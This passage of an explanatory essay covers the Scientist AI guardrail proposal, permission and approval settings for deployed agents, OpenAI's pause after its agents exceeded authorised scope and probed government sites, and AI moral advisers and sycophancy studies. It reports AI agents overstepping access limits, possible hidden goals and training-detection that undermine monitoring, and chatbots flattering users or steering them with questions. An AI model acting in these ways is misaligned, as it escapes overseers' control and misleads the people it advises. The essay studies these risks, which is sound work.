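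The argument also doesn't cover misuse, because an honest answer helps whoever receives it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI whose advice reaches both an attacker and a defender in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that in almost all such games, advice that lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets the attacker work out his, if he can compute at least as well as she can.

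In a simpler example, both players search for a treasure worth 1 in one of two places, and they share it if they choose the same place. The defender gets 0.75 on average if the AI tells only her where the treasure is, but 0.5 if it tells both players, which is no more than if it told neither.

A guardrail could avoid some of this harm. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which telling both players everything gives the defender an average of 0.5, but revealing only the facts that help her raises it to 0.75. Such a guardrail requires knowing in advance which facts favour which side. A company could also vet its users, and the theorem would then no longer apply because the AI would know whom it was advising.

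Finally, the predictor's internal calculations may encode beliefs that the system can't express as statements, and the explainer wouldn't show these. This is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. They argue that hidden beliefs would be dangerous only if they led to coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions, which the bound is meant to make unlikely. Safety again depends on the two unmeasured factors in the cases where hidden knowledge matters most.

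### Objections and replies

When a forecast changes events, an accurate predictor can look as if it is steering them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested predicting events in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect, much as a counterfactual oracle does. The 2026 version of the proposal treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor must forecast, and leaves the scaffold to choose among forecasts that would come true. This answers the worry that the predictor will choose among them to serve a hidden goal. Someone still has to decide which self-fulfilling forecast to publish, but they can write down the rule for choosing, and others can dispute it.

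Withholding the answer may also affect the outcome. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, an AI that wants to help a defender announces her strength whenever she is strong. An attacker who hears nothing concludes that she is weak and attacks, so the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. Similarly, if depositors knew that the guardrail blocked alarming forecasts, "no prediction" could start a bank run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice and say that other cases need separate analysis.

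Another objection is that goals may arise inside the predictor even if training doesn't reward them. Mattsson and colleagues ask why a highly capable oracle would not act directly in the world or try to change its containment. They also cite the older argument that isolation gives little protection if the AI is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues reply that their proposal trains the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences, whereas earlier proposals boxed a superintelligence that had already been trained.

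If a goal-seeking process did form in the network, they argue, it would have to appear in the explainer's statements or cause coordinated errors that increase the loss. The predictor might also assign a high probability to some hidden schemer being the best explanation of its data. If honest, it would report that probability and raise its estimates of harm. These replies give reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than under ordinary training, but they don't rule out a network that gives sensible explanations and errs only where it matters. Mattsson and colleagues discuss the 2025 proposal but do not assess the later bound.

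Competitors may also build more useful systems by letting them act. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases, run code and call other tools, while the predictor only receives the results. If a learned component chooses the searches, it must be judged by whether they improve the predictions. They also argue that a good enough predictor, using the same data and computing power as a language model, would keep all the information needed to predict text as that model does. They have not tested this. Their rule also forbids training the predictor on the results of its own actions, which is how developers make agents better at long tasks.

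Cost is a further obstacle, because the full design's predictor does not start from an existing language model and LawZero would have to pay to train it from scratch. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. Starting from an existing model would be cheaper and could test whether the new training makes that model more honest, but it might keep goals it had already learned by imitation.

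Scientist AI could also arrive too late. Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents, but is increasingly confident of succeeding in a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). As a guardrail, the predictor could make existing agents safer without first replacing them. But if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agents, LawZero still has to keep up with the companies that build them. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio calls for a slowdown, which would also give his project more time.

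The last objection concerns moral claims. The system can accurately record that someone said "torture is wrong" whether or not moral statements can be true. If they can be true, Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the system will find the true ones. A person who asked whether a policy was just could learn what others have said and what the policy would probably do, but would have no assurance that the system's moral verdict was right.

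The guardrail still needs a definition of harm. Mattsson and colleagues object that building a safe oracle already requires some success in giving AI the right values, since the oracle must know whom to help less. Bengio and colleagues leave people to specify *H*, and admit that a definition that could withstand a system trying to exploit it would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They reply that *H* need not be perfect, because the predictor is not trained to get around it. This is an advantage over training an agent to avoid harm, but the guardrail will still miss any harm that its designers left out.

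### Results, money and plans

The 2026 paper does not report training a predictor. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but these did not test the Scientist AI design. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by switching off part of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained, which matters for any safety test that assumes it can't distinguish training from use.

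LawZero began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of Canada's November budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists contributions of $150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian partners Hypertec and 5C. It expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's leading models and to help scientists form hypotheses. It is also working on agentic extensions of the predictor, but its safety argument does not yet cover them.

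## Limits placed between an answer and an action in deployed systems

Scientist AI would leave any action to the code around the predictor. Companies that sell language models already use surrounding code to control their products, although they train the models very differently. The same model can answer a question in a chat window or work through a company's files for an hour, depending on a few settings. Much of the published data on how people use these settings comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It mostly concerns Claude Code, an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer.

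### The settings

The most basic setting is the list of tools the model can use. Without any, it only returns text. A tool lets it request something from another program, such as a search or a payment, and the product's code either carries out the request or refuses it. Read-only tools return information, while write tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. A company might let an assistant read all its accounts but write only to a folder of drafts.

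Another setting controls what starts the system. A chatbot runs when someone sends it a message and stops once it has answered. Other products start a model on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an email arriving, so nobody has to request each run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents that run routine checks on the health of computer systems and agents that watch an inbox and alert staff to urgent messages.

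A product may store permissions as well as earlier conversations. A Claude Code user who clicks "don't ask again" turns one decision into a standing rule. Such rules can be much broader than they look. Permission to run any Python program, for instance, covers almost everything the computer can do, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere.

Developers can also limit how long a system runs, how many steps it takes or how much it spends. Some products stop when they encounter problems. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to review actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

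Finally, the product can require a person's approval before certain steps. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March, the agent asked by default before every file change and command.

Approval rules and limits on what a system may do are separate controls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme that sets them independently. One part says which actions a system may take part in, and the other says how far it may go alone:

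- A0: observe only
- A1: analyse, recommend or propose an action
- A2: act after a person or an equivalent outside check approves
- A3: act alone within set limits
- A4: also delegate limited authority to other systems.

Even a system at A1 can have a limit on how much spending it proposes. This is sensible because a proposal to pay a million pounds is dangerous if the person who receives it approves everything.

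### One disputed invoice

Suppose a company orders 120 chairs at £100 each. The supplier invoices it for £12,000, but the warehouse receives only 100 chairs. An accounts clerk has to handle the invoice, and the company could give her the same model in any of five configurations.

In the simplest system, the model has no tools. The clerk pastes the invoice and the delivery note into a chat window. The model replies that the bill is £2,000 too high and drafts a complaint. The clerk decides which documents to show it, whether the answer is right, whether to send the email and how much to pay.

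If the company adds read-only access to its records and email, the assistant can look for an explanation itself. It finds a message in which the supplier promised to deliver the other 20 chairs on Friday, so the bill may be early rather than wrong. The clerk still decides what to do, and the company decides which records the assistant may open. But the assistant now chooses which messages to read, and the clerk may not know what it missed.

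With write access and approval at each step, the assistant can propose paying £10,000 now, marking the other £2,000 as disputed and emailing the supplier. It takes each step only after the clerk clicks "approve". She can refuse any step or do it differently herself. However, she starts from a plan she didn't make, and she may have dozens of other invoices waiting.

The company could instead set limits in advance. Suppose the assistant may pay up to £10,000 for goods that have arrived and send routine emails, but must ask before changing an order. It pays for the 100 chairs and writes to the supplier without asking anyone. The supplier replies that it has run out of that model and offers 20 blue chairs at a discount. The assistant stops and asks the clerk to decide whether to accept them. Her manager had already authorised the payment and the email by setting the limits, probably before this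 invoice existed.

In unattended operation, the assistant starts whenever an invoice arrives and handles the dispute to the end, in this case by accepting the blue chairs. The staff can read a log and switch the system off, so they still decide whether to keep using it and whether to try to reverse what it did, but they may not learn about this decision until the chairs arrive.

### Five roles for the person

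Permissions describe what the software may do but not what the user does while it runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Person's role | How the work is divided | In the invoice dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs every action, and the agent acts on command | The clerk tells the agent to find the delivery note, then to draft an email |
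| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the person can edit the agent's work or take over at any time | The clerk phones the supplier while the agent compares the records |
| Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the person's expertise and preferences | The agent asks whether good relations with the supplier matter more than holding back the money |
| Approver | The agent contacts the person only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs an approval | The agent asks before accepting the blue chairs |
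| Observer | The agent plans and does everything, and the person can only monitor it or switch it off | The clerk reads about the blue chairs in the log |

In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme, the agent works alone most of the time even when the user is an "approver", who may specify beforehand when it has to ask. The word "consultant" can also mislead, because in this scheme it means a person who advises the agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes another that uses the word for an advisory AI that takes part only when a person calls on it.

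Companies can use the roles to decide how closely to control their systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that an organisation builds for itself and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But a product's settings don't guarantee that a person will perform the role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang say it is an open question how to keep approvers from losing interest and giving "meaningless approvals".

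### How much people let agents do

Anthropic's study of autonomy analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, before falling somewhat.

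This increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt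 more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Many users therefore acted part of the time as consultants in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense, whatever permissions they had set.

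Anthropic has a less complete view of agents that other companies build on its models. It can see individual requests to use a tool but can't link them into whole tasks. In a sample of nearly a million requests, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of requests on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision would be harder.

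These figures offer only limited reassurance. A task might consist of 99 harmless calls and one irreversible payment, so a small share of irreversible calls could still affect many tasks. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's check found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so human involvement is probably less common than the figures indicate. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test the result and undo a mistake. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a finance department would supervise an agent that pays invoices.

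### What a high approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because most requests are probably harmless and careful readers would approve them too.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requested commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. A user who approved 97% would have refused 300 commands, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none.

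People can step in often even when the approval rate is high. If users refused each request with an independent probability of 3%, they would refuse at least one in about 78% of sessions with 50 requests. The approval rate also leaves out every command that runs without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

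To find out whether people pay attention to permission prompts, researchers have to show them requests known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

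This is much better evidence that people were missing dangerous requests than the approval rate is. It may still exaggerate how careless people are at work, since the testers were not using their own files and had little to lose. The comparison with auto mode also depends on how many safe actions the check blocks, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

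Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of auto mode. All these results come from Anthropic, which was making the case for its own product.

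Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach. Still, the figure suggests that people use their judgement more when a question concerns the direction of the work than when it concerns one command among hundreds. The clerk might think harder about "Pay for 100 chairs and dispute the rest?" than about eight separate requests to update a database.

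Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans on 14 August and announced in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated check sits between the model and the action, as Scientist AI's guardrail would, but it mainly screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but goes back to reviewing the agent's work himself when it affects other teams.

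Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so this position suits its commercial interests. But if people catch only one planted command in seven, requiring their approval is not enough. They also need few enough requests that they can read each one, and enough information to tell a bad request from a good one.

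### Answers that a machine can check

In some fields, most clearly mathematics, a program can check an answer more reliably than a tired reader. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems.

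To use Lean, someone writes a claim and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on how eloquent the accompanying text is or what the model's training rewarded, so being able to persuade a human reader of a false proof doesn't help an adviser get it accepted.

A person still has to check that the formal claim matches the manuscript's claim. If the manuscript's claim covers all even numbers but its Lean version covers only those below 1,000, Lean will accept a valid proof of the weaker claim. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

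Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally verified.

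Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the AI mathematical work OpenAI had published to prove correct or fixable. He was concerned that the majority of it was unverified. OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it published ten results, each with a Lean proof. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff said they had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. The lack of a formal proof matters more when hundreds of results are published at once, because specialists need far longer to read them closely than to read ten.

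Few questions that people bring to an adviser can be checked as completely. In the invoice dispute, a program can confirm that 100 chairs at £100 cost £10,000 and that the warehouse signed for 100, but it can't determine whether the company should accept blue ones. Programmers can partly check code by running it against their tests, although the tests may miss a fault. Anthropic suggests that being able to test code helps explain why programmers adopted agents early, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take significant effort.

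### A pause on tool use

A developer can also take tools away from a model that already has them. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its own agents. After an incident on 20 September, the company stopped one training run. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed a fix and tested its security further. KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months.

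Inference means running a trained model to get an output. If the ban covered only inference "with tool-use", OpenAI's staff could still ask these models questions and read the answers. The company's most capable systems would then have been limited, for a short time, to the simplest configuration in the invoice example.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. The company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted 11 days.

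OpenAI now bars internet access during this training and uses web pages stored offline, which let a model practise searching and choosing what to read without contacting anyone outside. On the live web, even a search sends text to somebody else's computer, so a tool that only reads can still have outside effects. The company's systems keep some network connections that they need to operate, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The new restrictions apply to OpenAI's research environments, which are separate from the ones its customers use. OpenAI considers the restrictions strong enough to resume training but admits that future models may find other gaps.

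## AI advisers for a person examining their own values

Removing an AI adviser's tools doesn't limit its influence through conversation. This matters most when people ask about their own values, because they would normally use those values to judge the answer. A *value-reflection system* is an AI meant to help people examine, clarify or revise what they value. No program can check its output the way the proof assistant Lean checks a proof. Even the honest predictor that Bengio and colleagues hope to build would not be guaranteed to make correct moral judgments.

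Philosophers have mostly tried to design advisers that don't need to make moral judgments themselves. In some designs, users state their values and the system works out which choices fit them. In others, the system asks questions and users draw their own conclusions.

### Advice from a person's own principles

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would monitor its user, prompt them and give moral advice. The user would choose values from a long list and rank them. The AI would watch for conditions that impair judgement, such as lack of sleep, hunger or noise, point out likely biases, and recommend the action that best fits the ranking. People who disagree about ethics could all use it, since each would supply their own values. Savulescu and Maslen argued that it would also make people more autonomous by helping them overcome their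 psychological limitations.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea further. It begins with someone who wants to recycle a cup but throws it in the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. The person has the right values by their own standards and lacks only the information and time to apply them.

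The artificial moral advisor is modelled on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who used it to explain what moral statements mean. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all the facts in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The advisor would imitate much of this, but it would tell users what to do given their own principles, whereas Firth's observer makes no reference to anyone's particular principles.

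The user can state principles directly or choose a ready-made set, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one prepared by experts. A user who has no moral theory can answer questions about particular situations, and the advisor works out rules from the answers and stores them for later. It then gathers the relevant facts and lists options, ranked by how well each fits the user's standards.

Suppose Ruth is considering moving her father into a care home. He is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. The adviser asks what matters to her, and she gives 50% of the weight to his safety, 30% to his wishes and 20% to her own family's life. It then reads inspection reports, finds out what carers cost and scores each option out of ten on each of these. A weighted average of the scores is a simple way to produce the ranked list that Giubilini and Savulescu describe, though they don't prescribe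 a formula.

| Option | Safety | His wishes | Her family | Total with weights 50/30/20 | Total with weights 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| His own home, with a daily carer | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Ruth's house | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

The care home ranks first with Ruth's original weights. The benefit of consistency is that the adviser would give her the same answer after a calm weekend as after a frightening phone call. But if she moves ten points from safety to her father's wishes, the daily carer ranks first. More research could make the scores for the carer or the home more accurate, but it couldn't determine which set of weights is right for Ruth.

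### When the stated principles need revising

Ruth may have put safety first because she thought a responsible daughter would say so. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) proposes language models personalised to their users. It objects that earlier designs overlook how often people's values change and how many of those values are implicit. Inferring rules from a user's answers helps with implicit values but can make the problem of changing values worse. If Ruth answered the advisor's questions when her father was healthy, the advisor may apply her answers to a situation she hadn't imagined.

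Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice can prompt people to revise their principles. They rely on *reflective equilibrium*, the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. In their example, a utilitarian learns that her principles require her to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and look for another theory. Similarly, if Ruth recoils from the recommended care home, she could give more weight to her father's wishes, or she could decide that her reaction is guilt and keep her original weights.

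This reply works only when the advice feels wrong. If Ruth secretly wants her father to move, a principle that favours the care home will give her an answer she likes, and she will have no reason to question it. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, also object that once users have set their values, they need only accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from those values. They note that Savulescu and Maslen themselves recognised that such a machine might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

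Some users will have bad principles. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that experts add "moral filters", which might stop the adviser from recommending, say, killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. But these filters would do nothing about ordinary selfishness, such as that of a son who wants the cheapest home so that he can inherit more.

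Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser could gradually lead people towards better moral codes, as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". This is hard to reconcile with working from the user's own values, because somebody else would have to decide which codes are better. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), Klincewicz openly accepts the role of persuader. He thought Savulescu and Maslen's system too weak to guide behaviour and proposed one that would present arguments from a moral theory, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. Users would at least know which theory an argument came from, and could ask for the opposing case.

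### Questions in place of recommendations

Lara and Deckers wanted the user to do more of the thinking. In their Socratic design, the user always proposes the first solution. The system examines the reasons for it, and the user makes the final decision. The system would have no list of values to apply. It would draw on databases of science, language and logic and on the work of ethicists, and could use sensors to monitor the user's physical state. Lara and Deckers list six functions:

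- checking factual claims
- pointing out unclear concepts
- finding errors in logic
- comparing a judgement with common moral views and the main theories
- warning about tiredness and other conditions that impair judgement
- advising on how to carry out a decision once the user has made it.

In this version, Ruth starts by saying that her father has to move because he isn't safe at home. The assistant asks what she means by "safe". She says free from falls, and it asks whether she knows how often residents fall in the home she has chosen. She doesn't. It then points out that she let her father refuse an operation last year because the choice was his, and asks what makes this choice different. Ruth answers that a fall would affect her too, since she lies awake waiting for the phone to ring. The assistant asks whether that is her main reason.

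Ruth may leave without a recommendation, but she now knows that she was using "her father's safety" to mean both his safety and her own peace of mind. A better alarm system might deal with her worry at night without her having to move him. The ranking system would have missed this unless someone had already listed her peace of mind as a separate value. The conversation takes longer, though, and a tired person who needs to answer the care home by Friday may reasonably want a recommendation.

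Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) expanded the design into SocrAI, a conversational program based on continuous questioning. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) describes a proposal by Lara and Rodríguez-López to judge such a program's prompts by whether they increase the user's "argumentative productivity". This measures the user's reasoning rather than whether they reached a particular conclusion, but someone can also become more productive at rationalising what they already wanted.

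### How a question can lead

The assistant could have asked Ruth what her father would lose by leaving his home, or how she would feel if he fell and nobody found him until morning. Both are fair questions, but they push her toward opposite decisions. An adviser that only asks questions can therefore still steer a person by choosing which ones to ask and when to stop.

The scoring methods described earlier offer little protection when an adviser asks questions, because a question is neither true nor false. Developers would have to reward something else, such as the user's satisfaction, and the system could then learn to ask whatever questions lead the user to a satisfying conclusion.

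Lara and Deckers recognise that the software would need safeguards against favouring particular values or theories, but one of its proposed functions shows how hard neutrality is. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) observes that the check for "ethical plausibility" points towards substantive moral content, even though they offer it as neutral knowledge. One of their sample questions is whether the user knows that a value is uncommon. An early opponent of slavery would have heard that question often. Lara and Deckers reply that the assistant shouldn't favour common sense and should mention it only so that people think more carefully when they depart from it. Even so, people with unusual views would have to defend themselves more often than everyone else.

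They also expect the assistant to be more persuasive than a human partner. People would trust its record and its freedom from human weaknesses, and developers could increase that trust by matching its personality and emotional tone to the user's. Users would also feel proud of the conclusion because they had reached it themselves. These features would help a good assistant, but they would make a biased one harder to detect. Ruth knows when she is following a recommendation, but if a series of questions leads her to the same decision, she may remember it as entirely her own.

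The case for advisers that ask questions is stronger for moral skill. Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that people who hand over moral decisions will lose confidence and ability in making them. They add that if a ranking system stopped working, its users might decide little better than they did before they had it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) cites a similar distinction by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent.

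How much this matters depends on the decision. People lose little moral skill by letting an app find out where a bin's contents go, but deciding what a daughter owes her father exercises the abilities Vallor has in mind. Lara and Deckers argue from the design of their system and did not test it on users. A useful trial would give each person one of the two advisers for several months, then compare how the groups reason about new dilemmas without it.

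### Reflection tools built on language models

Language models have made both kinds of adviser much easier to build. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026), for example, uses several language-model agents to implement the reflective-equilibrium approach. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), critics increasingly prefer the Socratic role because they see moral reasoning more as adapting to experience and circumstances than as applying fixed rules.

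Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, describes an AI coach called "reflection scaffolding" in its *Design Sketches* (2026). Users supply journals, voice notes or a calendar, optionally with video, and agree with the coach on what help they want. The coach builds a psychological map of the user, which is encrypted and stored on the user's device. It asks questions, pushes back, and tries to separate what the person wants from what they think they should want. Besides conversation, it offers small experiments to try and later check-ins.

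For Ruth, an experiment might be a two-week trial stay at the care home. Neither of the older designs emphasised experiments, but people sometimes find out what they value by trying it. If her father enjoys the company, or if she sleeps no better, both will have learned something that more questions might not have revealed.

Another of the sketches, "deep briefing", would give Ruth a short report on the options, the people affected, similar cases and the main uncertainties. She could expand any part of it or change an assumption and run the analysis again. "Guardian angels" would warn people who seem about to do something they would seriously regret. All these tools should leave the choice with the user. But Forethought warns of similar tools, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people, and a detailed description of someone's fears would be useful to either kind.

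*Guardian Angels* (2026), a forum post with a similar name, instead proposes a "digital twin", a language model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences. A twin should reduce conflicts of interest between user and assistant. It seems less suitable for examining one's values, because a faithful twin of Ruth would share her assumption that safety comes first. It would be more useful as a record of her past views, which she could compare with her current ones.

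Training such tools well requires a way to recognise good advice. Ratings given at the end of a conversation favour advice that feels good. Forethought's sketch of a better recommendation system combines several kinds of evidence, including ratings collected a few days later and occasional longer interviews. The same approach could help train a coach, since Ruth might value an uncomfortable conversation more after a week. But later ratings still measure approval, and if the coach had changed Ruth's standards, she could rate it highly by the new ones. Forethought describes its sketches as rough and admits that data on what people endorse after reflection may be hard to collect.

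### How far chatbot advice moves people

The best-known early experiment on moral advice from a chatbot dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT sometimes produced arguments for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes arguments against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human moral adviser.

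Krügel and colleagues found that participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. The researchers concluded that telling people they are dealing with an AI is not enough to ensure responsible use, and recommended training in digital literacy.

The inconsistency was found in an early model and is weak evidence about current ones. The participants' mistake about their own minds is more likely to remain relevant, because it doesn't depend on the version of ChatGPT. A consistent chatbot would still be a problem, because it would push all its users in the same direction and they might still not notice.

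Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended this work in two studies with 1,925 participants. Advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as advice from an expert, including decisions that were not about moral questions. It influenced decisions based on negative emotions less, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from either source, while trust in AI did not explain who was susceptible. Someone like Ruth, who is anxious about making a mistake with her father, may therefore be easier to influence even if she is sceptical of chatbots.

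### Flattery in personal conflicts

The advice in these experiments took one side of a dilemma regardless of who was reading it. Real chatbots also respond to the person, and often take that person's side, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, which included deception and forgery.

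Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or critical.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
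|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the sycophantic and critical conditions on a seven-point scale. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew much more than the chatbot did. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

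Participants preferred the sycophantic replies. In the live chat, they rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to return. Some called a chatbot objective or fair when it had merely echoed them. Making the tone less human didn't reduce the replies' effect on their judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

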